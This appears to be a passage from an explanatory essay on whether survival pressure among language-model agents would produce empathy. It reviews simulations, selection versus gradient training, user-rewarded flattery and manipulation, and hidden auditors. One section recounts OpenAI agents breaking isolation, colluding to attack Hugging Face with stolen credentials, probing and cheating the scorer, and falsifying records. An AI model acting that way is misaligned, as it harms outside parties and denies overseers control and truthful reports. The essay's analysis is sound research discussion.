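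When the researchers hid the types, universal agents survived in all four runs, compared with four of eight in the baseline. But a result at least that lopsided would occur by luck about one time in seven. Allowing only one round of talk should also make judging harder, and Zhou and colleagues cite that setting to support their conclusion, but reciprocal agents survived there in three runs and universal agents in only two. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from four runs in one setting.

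If this result holds up, it is a problem for the contextual-sensitivity half of the hypothesis, because universal agents attend least to whom they are dealing with. They would be winning because the burden of sensitivity outweighs its benefit when information is poor, much as an agent in the earlier calculations should help without checking need if checking is too burdensome. Selection would then produce broad kindness with little sensitivity to context.

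Hiding agents' types also helped the kin-focused agents. Others saw them being generous, mistook them for cooperators, and discovered only after long acquaintance that they were generous only to family. Unlike the mimics in the trust game, who gained by sending a false signal, these agents gained because their neighbours read too much into real generosity.

### Which disposition wins, and whether one arises

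Zhou and colleagues gave the agents their moral dispositions, so the experiment can test which disposition survives but not whether survival pressure would produce one. Universal agents were kind from the first step because they were instructed to be, and the researchers describe the behaviour of individual agents as instruction-following. When they had GPT-5 guess each agent's type from its conduct, it was right about 89 percent of the time, which confirms that the instructions worked and that the kindness came from them.

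Without mutation, selection could only remove types from the original four. Even if the most successful disposition in this world were to help anyone badly hurt and ignore everyone else, it could never appear, because no agent started with it and no child could acquire it.

The researchers also gave all agents the goal of surviving and reproducing, whereas the instructions in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation mentioned death but set no goal. A universal agent was therefore told both to stay alive and to care for others, and its behaviour shows how GPT-5-mini balances the two instructions.

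Even so, the study offers evidence that the simulated towns could not about whether concern, however it arises, can survive competition with narrower dispositions in a society of language-model agents. Concern for everyone lasted in 12 of 20 runs, even though selfish agents were present from the start. By comparison, André and Nolfi's robots quickly lost their general helpfulness when they met unrelated partners. Broad helping may have lasted longer among language models because they can talk before they act and remember who helped.

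### Letting advice and personality evolve

Two studies from 2024 had already let new variants appear. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play the Donor Game, in which one agent decides how much of its resources to give up and its partner receives twice that amount. Partners change, but a donor can see how the recipient treated earlier partners. An agent that gives nothing and still receives gifts ends up richest, so generosity lasts only if agents give less to stingy ones.

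In Vallinder and Hughes's study, each agent wrote a strategy before playing. At the end of a generation, the richest half survived, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The strategies varied and were passed on as plain-language advice, while the models' weights stayed the same. The study found that cooperation grew over the generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became much more generous than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. When given the option to punish others at their own expense, the Claude agents could use it to raise cooperation further.

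The same selection therefore had different results in three models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that survival pressure mostly determines how agents behave. The models evidently differed in the strategies they tended to write and in how they built on good ones, and those tendencies came from their training.

The game also gives agents little opportunity to show empathy. Donors learn what a recipient has done, so they can respond to its reputation, but no agent is hungry or hurt. A gift is worth as much to a rich agent as to a poor one, so generosity can spread without any agent noticing that another needs help.

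*An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior using a large language model* (Suzuki and Arita, 2024) applied selection to personality instead of strategy. Each agent's "gene" was a short, plain-language description of a personality. A language model, its weights again fixed, read the description and decided whether someone like that would cooperate or defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with higher payoffs passed on more copies of their descriptions, and a language model reworded some of the copies as mutations. Cooperative and selfish personalities repeatedly displaced each other.

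This is full selection, with variation, inheritance and unequal copying. Of the language-model experiments described here, it comes closest to what the forum author imagined. But the variation comes from human language. When a mutation changes "cautious" to "considerate", the population gains a complete human disposition in one step, because the model was already trained on text showing how considerate people behave. André and Nolfi's robots, which had no human text to draw on, never evolved reciprocity unaided.

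Selection here also did not favor real concern over imitated concern, since a description such as "pretends to be considerate" would have spread just as well if it led to the same choices.

### Norms that outlast their authors

An agent can also take up a considerate habit from its neighbours. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied this with a shared resource, such as a lake of fish. An agent's catch is

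catch = α × effort × stock

where α is how efficient fishing is. What remains in the lake grows back fastest when the lake is half full, so everyone does better in the long run if everyone holds back a little. Each agent has to consume a fixed amount every round, and it starves if its wealth drops below zero. It can pay to punish another agent, and at the end of each round the group votes on a rule about fishing.

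Gupta and colleagues withheld the payoff formula from the language models. In most earlier games of this type, the instructions state what each action earns, and a model may just recall a cooperative strategy from pretraining. Here, agents had to work out the consequences of their actions from what happened to them and to others. This makes the test stricter, though a model could still recognise a story about overfishing.

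The researchers first checked the design with simple rule-following agents, which copied richer peers. The probability that agent *i* adopts the strategy of agent *k* was

1 / (1 + e^(−δ(wealth of k − wealth of i)))

where δ sets how strongly wealth matters. With δ at 1, an agent copies a peer that is 2 units richer about 88 percent of the time, and one that is 2 units poorer about 12 percent of the time. Successful strategies therefore multiply even though no agent reproduces. Small random changes to the copied strategies supply variation. Among these agents, cooperation faded once the researchers switched off punishment.

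Language-model agents read a short description of what some peers had done and how they had fared, then decided what to do, rather than copying strategies in this way. Variation came from the rules they proposed and from the randomness of generated text. The winning rule carried over from round to round and was shown to every agent, while the weights stayed the same. Gupta and colleagues tested rich and poor environments with agents that began as altruistic or selfish. They report that punishment and social learning can lead to cooperation across different models, but that models differ systematically in how well they sustain it.

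Starvation caused almost no selection among the agents. The study treats a society as having collapsed as soon as one agent starves, so its measure of success ends before deaths could change the mix of agents. Any increase in cooperation came from agents learning and voting. The study therefore bears more on whether a group of language models can maintain considerate rules when resources are short than on whether its members come to care about each other. An agent can limit its catch to avoid punishment by the group without caring about the others' welfare.

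*TerraLingua* (2026) adds shortages and limited lifespans to a world in which agents can leave written artefacts behind. Later agents read, use and extend these artefacts, so ideas vary and accumulate across generations while the model's weights stay fixed. The paper reports cooperative norms and division of labour. In such a world, some of what looks like an agent's character may be stored in these artefacts rather than in the agent. For example, a newcomer could follow a dead agent's note asking others to feed the hungry without having inherited any kindness, and might stop if somebody erased the note.

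## Would gradient descent give the same result as natural selection?

Gradient descent and natural selection can give exactly the same result when they choose among a fixed list of behaviours. In other cases, the result depends on how a system stores its behaviours and whose score counts.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. The training program calculates how the network's score would change if each weight were slightly larger, moves every weight a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. In natural selection, variants arise by chance and those that leave more copies become more common, without any calculation of which changes would help.

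### Where the two agree

Suppose an agent can answer a distressed user in a considerate way, which earns 3 coins on average, or in a curt way, which earns 2. It stores one adjustable number for each option, a and b, and a function called a softmax turns them into the probability of a considerate answer:

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Ordinary gradient learning looks for the biggest gain in average earnings for a given change in a and b. A variant called the natural gradient looks for the biggest gain for a given change in the probabilities themselves. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) includes a short derivation showing that, under the natural gradient,

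rate of change of p = p × (payoff of the considerate answer − average payoff)

This is the continuous form of the replicator equation. Here p is one agent's probability of being considerate, whereas in a population it would be the share of considerate agents. If p starts at 0.1, the average payoff is 2.1 and the considerate answer's payoff is 0.9 higher, so p initially grows at a rate of 0.09. It reaches one half after 2.2 units of time, or after 4.6 units if it starts at 0.01.

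Ordinary gradient learning picks up rare behaviour more slowly than selection does. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that this kind of learning scales the adjustment to each option by that option's current probability. At the same learning rate, the considerate answer would take 6.6 units of time to go from 10 percent to 50 percent, and 54 units to get there from 1 percent. A kind habit that a model almost never shows could therefore spread much faster by selection.

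Preference training that reaches its optimum gives exactly the same result as selection with fixed scores. Training multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(score/β), and the replicator equation produces the same mixture after 1/β units of time. A kinder answer that rises from 10 to 45 percent in training would rise by the same amount in a population under selection.

### Whose score counts

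In a society, an agent's payoff also depends on what others do, and the replicator equation may then no longer lead toward higher fitness. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) notes that the equation follows a gradient only in special cases.

Gradient descent and natural selection can give very different results in Alger and Weibull's prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 7 while the cooperator gets 2. If a share x of the population cooperates and players meet at random, the average payoff is 3 + 3x − x², which rises from 3 to 5 as cooperation spreads. A developer who used gradient descent to raise the whole group's average payoff would get universal cooperation. But a defector always earns 1 + x more than a cooperator, so selection on individual payoffs leads to universal defection, as does gradient learning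 if each agent follows only its own payoff.

Language models show the same pattern. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained agents built on one 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a standard gradient method that samples several answers and makes the better ones more likely. Agents that learned from the sum of both players' rewards cooperated, while those that learned from their own reward exploited partners that let them. Another gradient method, Advantage Alignment, takes account of how players influence each other's learning. It produced agents that cooperated with cooperators and defected against a constant defector, a simple form of contextual sensitivity that didn't require selection.

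The equation also takes the list of strategies as given and lets each one become more or less common separately. In a real brain or network, one change can affect behaviour in many situations. An animal's genes guide the growth of a brain, which then learns, rather than containing the behaviour themselves. The equation doesn't determine who meets whom either, so assortment, which decides whether selection favours helping relatives, has to come from outside it.

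### The genome bottleneck

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the difference in storage matters a lot. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online resources, they point out that natural selection has to build a whole brain from a small genome. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive.

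Human ancestors did better if they looked friendly. It was simpler for a genome to build a brain that really likes its friends than one that fakes friendship whenever that helps, because faking would take instructions for a huge variety of situations. People also had to look honest before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe, so a real attachment to honesty was useful early on.

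Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Llama 3.1 405B, one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a model can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it has much less need for a general disposition to be a friend. This would explain why mimicry might be harder to build into an animal than into a language model. DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations fit the argument, since concern was stable in them only when keeping separate rules carried a large enough penalty.

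The argument is about storage, though, and replacing gradient descent with selection wouldn't change how much storage there is. If Llama's weights were evolved, there would still be 405 billion of them to store patterns in. The I-Coin economy has no bottleneck either, because a cloned agent receives a complete model rather than a small set of instructions for growing one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, survival pressure on language models lacks one of the main things that made real friendliness an efficient solution for humans.

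*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same resources, argues that human ancestors could predict each other by using their own brains as a template, much as Kulveit suggested. This led to empathy because they felt some of what they imagined others feeling. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. But agents of the same design could use themselves as templates for each other, as Yoshida and Man's agents did when they learned to read a partner's energy. The shortcut might therefore work between agents even if it doesn't work between agents and users.

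Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect selection to produce human kindness reliably either. They argue that if evolution started again from something like a jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce the same values, and that biologists don't understand the causes well enough to recreate them. They imagine aliens that were good at mathematics before they formed large groups, and so evolved exact instincts about which relatives shared 50 percent of their genes and which shared 12.5 percent, but no general goodwill.

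Nobody can rerun evolution to check, but lions and meadow voles show that hunger and early death often fail to produce broad concern for others. Rats and prairie voles do help companions, but they may have inherited the basis for this from an ancestor they share with humans, so they don't count as independent cases of it evolving. The forum author's hypothesis also doesn't require a full rerun, since selection would only have to produce some kind of empathy, not the whole of human values.

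### Is a trained network so different?

Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this but think the tendency is much weaker than in evolution. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer by training them on friendly conversations, and this also changed the models' answers to quite different questions. That looks more like one broad disposition than a collection of stored replies, which suggests that the tendency can still be strong. However, the simplest solution for a pretrained model may be to play a warm character, which it can already do and which may be no more complicated than being warm.

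Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Selection can change a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing the animal learns. Gradient descent and human learning both directly change the network that produces the behaviour, so the result should follow the training more closely. They give the example of a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest, who will very probably come to condemn it too. Pope drew a similar contrast in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), noting that what animals learn is lost when their generation dies.

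If much of human kindness comes from upbringing, then training could give an AI some of it without any struggle to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that culture shapes values, and they credit Christian universalism with helping to end slavery. But they argue that culture had this effect by acting on human brains, and that a different species would have responded differently to the same history. Children do seem to need some inborn trait for upbringing to build on, such as a liking for company.

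Both sides agree that gradient descent controls a network more finely than selection controls a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a network has more room for imitation, while Barnett and colleagues infer that its behaviour will be more predictable. Both could be right, because fine control makes a model fit whatever its developers measure, and they mostly measure how its answers look.

Models also start from human text. Barnett and colleagues point out that the worst things chatbots have done, such as flattering users, blackmailing people and praising Hitler, are human failings, not alien ones. If human vices carry over from the text, human kindness might too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. The order of learning also supports their view, because human ancestors had to look honest before they could lie well, whereas a language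 model has read about many kinds of lies before anyone trains it to be honest.

### Evolving the weights of a language model

Since 2025, researchers have shown that they can fine-tune large language models without gradient descent. In an evolution strategy, a program makes many copies of a model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. It scores the copies on a task and then moves the original model towards the noise that worked best:

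new weights = old weights + α × average over copies of (score × noise)

Here α sets the step size, and each score is relative to the average. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to adjust all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 copies per round. In one task, the model had to combine numbers such as 100, 50, 6 and 3 to reach a target such as 950. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 31.2 to 66.8 percent with this method, and to 55.1 percent with the best gradient method tried.

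These copies never interact, and the program merges them into a single parent after every round, so none starts its own lineage. The method can even approximate gradient descent. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the update approaches the ordinary gradient in very large networks if the noise is small enough. They also used the method, with populations of up to about a million, to pretrain a small language model from scratch.

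In practice, the two methods can still produce different models. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 110 times as far. Most of that movement was a random walk in directions that hardly affected the score. Their theory predicts more of this drift when the method uses fewer copies of the model, just as genetic drift is stronger in small populations. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. Drift could also change how a model treats people, but that change would be random rather than a by-product of a selected trait.

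Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, attribute this kind of forgetting to overfitting the training set rather than to the large movement itself. They also found that evolution strategies preserved a wider range of correct solutions. In 15 of 18 comparisons, models trained on school mathematics with GRPO were less likely than the original models to find a right answer within 16 or 32 attempts. If social behaviour works the same way, gradient training might lose unusual ways of being considerate that an evolution strategy would keep, but the study measured only reasoning.

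Qiu and colleagues also found a difference in cheating. When they rewarded a model for short answers, training with GRPO sometimes led it to produce brief strings of meaningless symbols, unless they added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Training with evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty. They explain this by saying that evolution strategies favour solutions that still work when the weights change slightly, which tricks usually don't. This would favour real concern over imitation only if small weight changes disrupted imitation more easily, which nobody has shown.

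The closest thing to a comparison on social behavior is an experiment by Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give answers that people would find helpful and harmless, once with an evolution strategy and once with GRPO. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same reward model. When GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the evolution strategy's in 12 percent of cases and GRPO's in 12 percent, and judged the other 76 percent ties. The evolution strategy adjusted only a small set of numbers, which is a kind of bottleneck, but the model kept everything it had stored in pretraining.

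That result suggests that changing the method alone makes little difference to how considerate individual answers look. It doesn't show what either model would do if helping someone left it worse off. Other recent work with evolutionary methods also leaves the question open. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies to improve models' judgement of their own knowledge. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) used what it calls evolutionary training for negotiation and word games, but scored the agents by how often they won.

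Nobody appears to have trained the same language-model agents in the same society by both selection and gradient descent, and then compared how they treat a partner in need. Such an experiment would have to give both groups the same starting model and credit each agent with the same rewards. Otherwise, if one group learned from individual rewards and the other from shared rewards, for example, the effect of that difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of evolution.

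## What else would survival pressure select for?

Survival pressure would also select for flattery, deception and loyalty to other agents over people, wherever those traits help an agent survive with less effort than empathy does. Studies of chatbots suggest that users often reward flattery when they rate an answer immediately, but reward good advice when they rate it after seeing the results.

### The argument that competition breeds selfishness

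The best-known argument that competition would make AI systems worse is Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection even if they never copy themselves, because developers copy or imitate the versions that work.

Suppose two companies each use an agent to run their advertising. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, because it can also break the law when doing so is profitable and hard to detect. Its company does better, and others copy it. Hendrycks expects the same success for agents that merely appear useful, gather influence, or make themselves hard to switch off. He calls such agents selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

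Altruism evolves in nature, but Hendrycks argues that the usual mechanisms wouldn't make AIs altruistic towards people. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer, and they may have little that a far more capable AI needs. Kin selection would lead AI agents to favour other agents, which resemble them much more than people do. (He states Hamilton's rule backwards, but this doesn't affect his argument, because the relatedness between an agent and a person is about zero.) Competition between groups would favour AI-only groups once people contributed nothing to mixed ones. He also argues that intelligence wouldn't necessarily make AIs moral, since an AI could discover that harming people is wrong and do it anyway.

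Hendrycks offers theory and analogies rather than experiments. Some results fit his argument, such as the robots that evolved to hide food and the simulated town whose thieves all survived. But he assumes that whoever chooses among the agents will fail to select against selfishness.

### Wild animals and domesticated ones

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. In the wild, nobody does, and animals that grab food and protect themselves usually leave more offspring. But people seldom let a dog that has bitten a child breed again. Both processes meet Lewontin's conditions, but only selection that nobody directs tends to produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think AI is closer to a domesticated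 species, because people decide which models to build, release and retire.

They call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. Belyaev's foxes qualify, but house cats only partly qualify because most choose their own mates. That complicates the forum author's hope that the I-Coin economy will produce "cats". Domesticated animals also aren't necessarily gentle. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

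Competition between companies doesn't have to make their products dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because an airline with a poor safety record loses customers. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry (2025), in an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, concludes that companies have a reason to supply safe and accurate AI if consumers want it.

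A selfish agent might behave well only while people were selecting which agents to keep. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Selection could produce such an agent only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and its designers failed to notice and select against it. This reply works well for traits that people dislike, but less well for flattery, which needs no hidden motive. Users may enjoy being flattered and think the service is excellent.

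Both sides, including Boudry and Friederich, would expect selfish and dangerous AI systems to evolve if systems copied themselves and competed for money and computing power without supervision. Survival pressure can also select for resistance to correction, because agents that people can't easily change or switch off tend to last longer.

The I-Coin economy falls between the two kinds of selection. People clone the agents they like, which is a form of breeding, but agents also pay one another and absorb what they want from dead agents. The users practise what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people favour the animals they like without planning the breed. Belyaev's team tested every fox against one standard, whereas a user picks an agent to meet an immediate need, so the outcome depends on what users happen to like.

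### What do users reward?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company thought the change had weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI had released the update because users in a small trial liked it, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

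This was training rather than selection among agents, but the two methods give similar results when they reward the same thing. Rewarding immediate approval favoured flattery. After a public outcry, the company removed the flattery, which it could do because it had the power to overrule the ratings. The I-Coin economy has no equivalent of that company once the hidden auditors are gone.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies more highly, trusted the model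 more, and were more willing to use it again. An agent whose survival depended on users returning would therefore benefit from flattering them.

User feedback can also reward contextual sensitivity without concern for the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only about 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Real users may respond differently, but a breeder would miss this kind of fault because the agent behaves well with almost everyone who tests it.

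Survival pressure could also select for manipulation, depending on how an agent's success with users is measured. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies were manipulative, for instance making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased users' activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to abandon the app. An economy that rewarded agents for each message would therefore favour these tactics, while one that rewarded them for each year a user stayed might select against them.

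People also value attention. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that feeling heard helped explain the benefit. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. The episode supports the forum author's belief that attachment can keep an AI in existence, but it doesn't show whether people missed being understood or being agreed with.

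The best evidence that delay changes what people reward comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to advise shoppers. When raters judged the advice immediately, the chatbots learned to please shoppers by misleading them about the products, and satisfaction rose while the shoppers' real benefit fell. The researchers then showed raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before they rated the advice. Chatbots trained on these later ratings helped real people reach their goals more often and left them more satisfied.

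This supports the idea that user choice can reward real help when people find out how the advice turned out. Shopping is an easy case, though, because a buyer soon notices if a television lacks a feature. Someone a chatbot talked out of apologising to a friend may never learn what an apology would have achieved.

### Whom would evolved empathy cover?

Even if selection produced concern, it might extend only to other agents, or only to some of them. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles showed in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) how generosity within a group can evolve together with hostility to outsiders. People in their model inherit two traits. They are either altruists, who help their own group at their own expense, or not, and they are either tolerant of other groups or parochial, meaning hostile to them.

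| | Altruist | Not an altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial | Helps the group and fights for it | Hostile to outsiders, but leaves the fighting to others |
| Tolerant | Helps the group and trades with outsiders | Trades with outsiders and helps nobody |

Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone, because altruists make sacrifices that their neighbours avoid, and parochial people miss the gains from trade. But parochial altruists win wars, and their children replace the people they defeated.

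Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, one with 80 parochial altruists and the other with 20. Each altruist leaves 0.9 children, and everyone else leaves 1. Without war, the altruists' share of the whole population falls from 50 to 47 percent in a generation. If the group with 80 altruists wins a war and its children fill both territories, the share rises to 78 percent.

In Choi and Bowles's simulations, populations spent most of their time either with many parochial altruists and frequent wars, or with many tolerant non-altruists and few wars. Researchers dispute whether early humans fought often enough for parochial altruism to have evolved this way. The model also represents only behaviour, not feelings. Still, it is a reason to check how agents treat outsiders before taking their kindness to one another as a good sign. In an I-Coin economy, rival families of clones competing for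 clients could come to resemble warring groups.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI helped one another to their own disadvantage while attacking another company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company whose forum hosts the I-Coin thread. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

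The agents tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it, and some of their experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment. After others urged it on, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take down the program it was supposed to attack, then tried to delay by two hours. It gave in when a third agent argued that the information would save hundreds, though the investigators could not confirm that it went through with it. An agent that volunteered to test a way of forcing a reset never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the attempt.

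Other agents put their own tasks first. The agent that had proposed leaving scripts behind to spy on the scorer deleted its own script minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high. But the investigators noticed no agents that only used the others' work without contributing, and many agents shared discoveries that didn't help their own task.

The sacrifices are weaker evidence of concern for others than they seem, because recruiters sought out agents that thought they had little to lose. Many agents had already seen the secret string by cheating and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. In fact, OpenAI had not built that check, so they could have passed by submitting the string. Suppose an agent puts its own chance of passing at 5 percent and expects its experiment to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.05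 expected passes to give the others 3. Any agent that valued another's success at more than a sixtieth of its own would make that trade.

Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests three other explanations in i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026). Training to be agreeable may have made the agents give in to pressure, human writing may have taught them self-sacrifice, or developers may have trained them together for a shared reward. Agreeableness would explain why some agents hesitated and then yielded, but not why others offered help unprompted. The METR investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't show which explanation is right. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that the investigators could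 not rule out that the model had deceived them.

None of these explanations involves selection, and no agent was copied more because of what it did. The case is evidence only about whom the agents helped. They called one another peers, and many were copies of the same model. Of the 533 agents on the message board when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. The agents showed no hatred of the company and treated it only as a place to look for clues. So the pattern matches only half of Choi and Bowles's model, because the agents helped insiders but were indifferent to an outsider rather than hostile.

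In a more controlled study, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) placed five models in seven settings where they could help or harm other AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured their own kind, showing more regard for their own model family than for others. Opus showed more regard when the other model expressed more distress and when helping interfered less with its own task. This looks like limited concern combined with contextual sensitivity, although Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent regard. These models got their dispositions from training, but if agents like them competed, selection could act on their existing bias towards their own kind.

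### What would make agents depend on people?

Hendrycks thinks AI systems could learn to cooperate with one another but not with people, because AI systems and people lack the similarity, equality and mutual dependence that cooperation requires. Designers can do little about similarity, but they can change how much an agent's fortunes depend on a person's.

Let k be the share of a user's gain or loss that comes back to the agent. Helping the user then benefits the agent when

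kb > c

This is Hamilton's rule with shared fortunes in place of shared traits. Suppose a user mentions chest pain. Telling them to see a doctor at once costs the agent the 5 coins it would have earned by continuing the conversation, but is worth 1,000 coins to the user. The advice benefits the agent if k is above 0.5 percent. k could easily be that high if the user, having survived, would keep paying for years. But k is close to zero if the agent can quickly replace a lost customer.

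It can also be negative. In a four-week trial with 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The correlation doesn't show what caused what. But if lonely people talk more, an agent paid by the message loses income when its user makes friends. Hendrycks retells a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them.

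*AI Systems Have No Hunger* answers such worries by calling people the agents' "ultimate energy source". That may be true of the population as a whole, since payments between agents only move coins around among them. But an agent that exploits a user keeps the whole gain, while any loss of trust in the platform is spread over thousands of agents. Selection between individual agents would therefore favour exploiting users, even if that eventually ruined all the agents.

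For agents' concern to extend to people, each agent would have to depend for a long time on particular people it couldn't easily replace, and its survival would have to depend more on their welfare than on their attention. An agent might serve one household for ten years, with its income depending on how the family was doing a year after each piece of advice. This would reward helping the family, but it would favour concern over calculation only under the same conditions that favour concern among agents. It would also give the agent no reason to care about the neighbours. And if Hendrycks is right about how capable AI will become, the dependence would end once agents could support themselves without people.

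### Can gaming cost more than real quality?

Someone would have to measure how the family was doing, and agents would benefit from gaming that measure. The forum author expects agents to game any such system but doesn't think this defeats the idea. The author argues that nature is full of mimics and parasites, but evolution usually makes cheating a worse strategy than being good. In the author's view, the designers would only have to arrange the same for I-Coin agents.

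This is too optimistic as an account of evolution. Selection does not tend to make cheating disadvantageous. Cuckoos still lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the mimics in the trust game persist whenever checking uses more resources than it saves.

It is a reasonable design aim, and a commenter in the thread connects it with research on spot checks. Suppose a thoughtful answer costs an agent 10 coins to produce and a flattering one costs 4, while customers pay the same for both. Flattery then earns 6 coins more per answer. If a hidden auditor checks one answer in 20 and always recognises flattery, the fine has to exceed 120 coins to make flattery unprofitable. If the auditor recognises it only half the time, the fine has to exceed 240. Either fine would get an agent with a balance of 100 deleted, so an auditor that sometimes mistook kindness for flattery would delete good agents too.

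The author's other safeguard is that agents couldn't predict the auditors, so behaving well would be safest. The agents at OpenAI faced something similar, because the scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped, but they studied it anyway. Some left behind scripts that would message the others when the scorer opened a certain file, and one of these scripts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Expecting a strict check didn't make the agents honest either. Many had no honest way to pass, so they looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. I-Coin agents would meet their auditors repeatedly and could tell each other who got a bonus.

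Whether honesty can use fewer coins than faking depends on the task. If an agent writes a program, users can run it, and a fake that passes every test may take as much work as a real one. But when an agent comforts a bereaved person, careful attention uses many coins and a soothing formula uses few, and neither the user nor an auditor can easily tell them apart. The author's reply is therefore weakest for empathy, the trait for which it matters most.

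## What evidence would count for or against the hypothesis?

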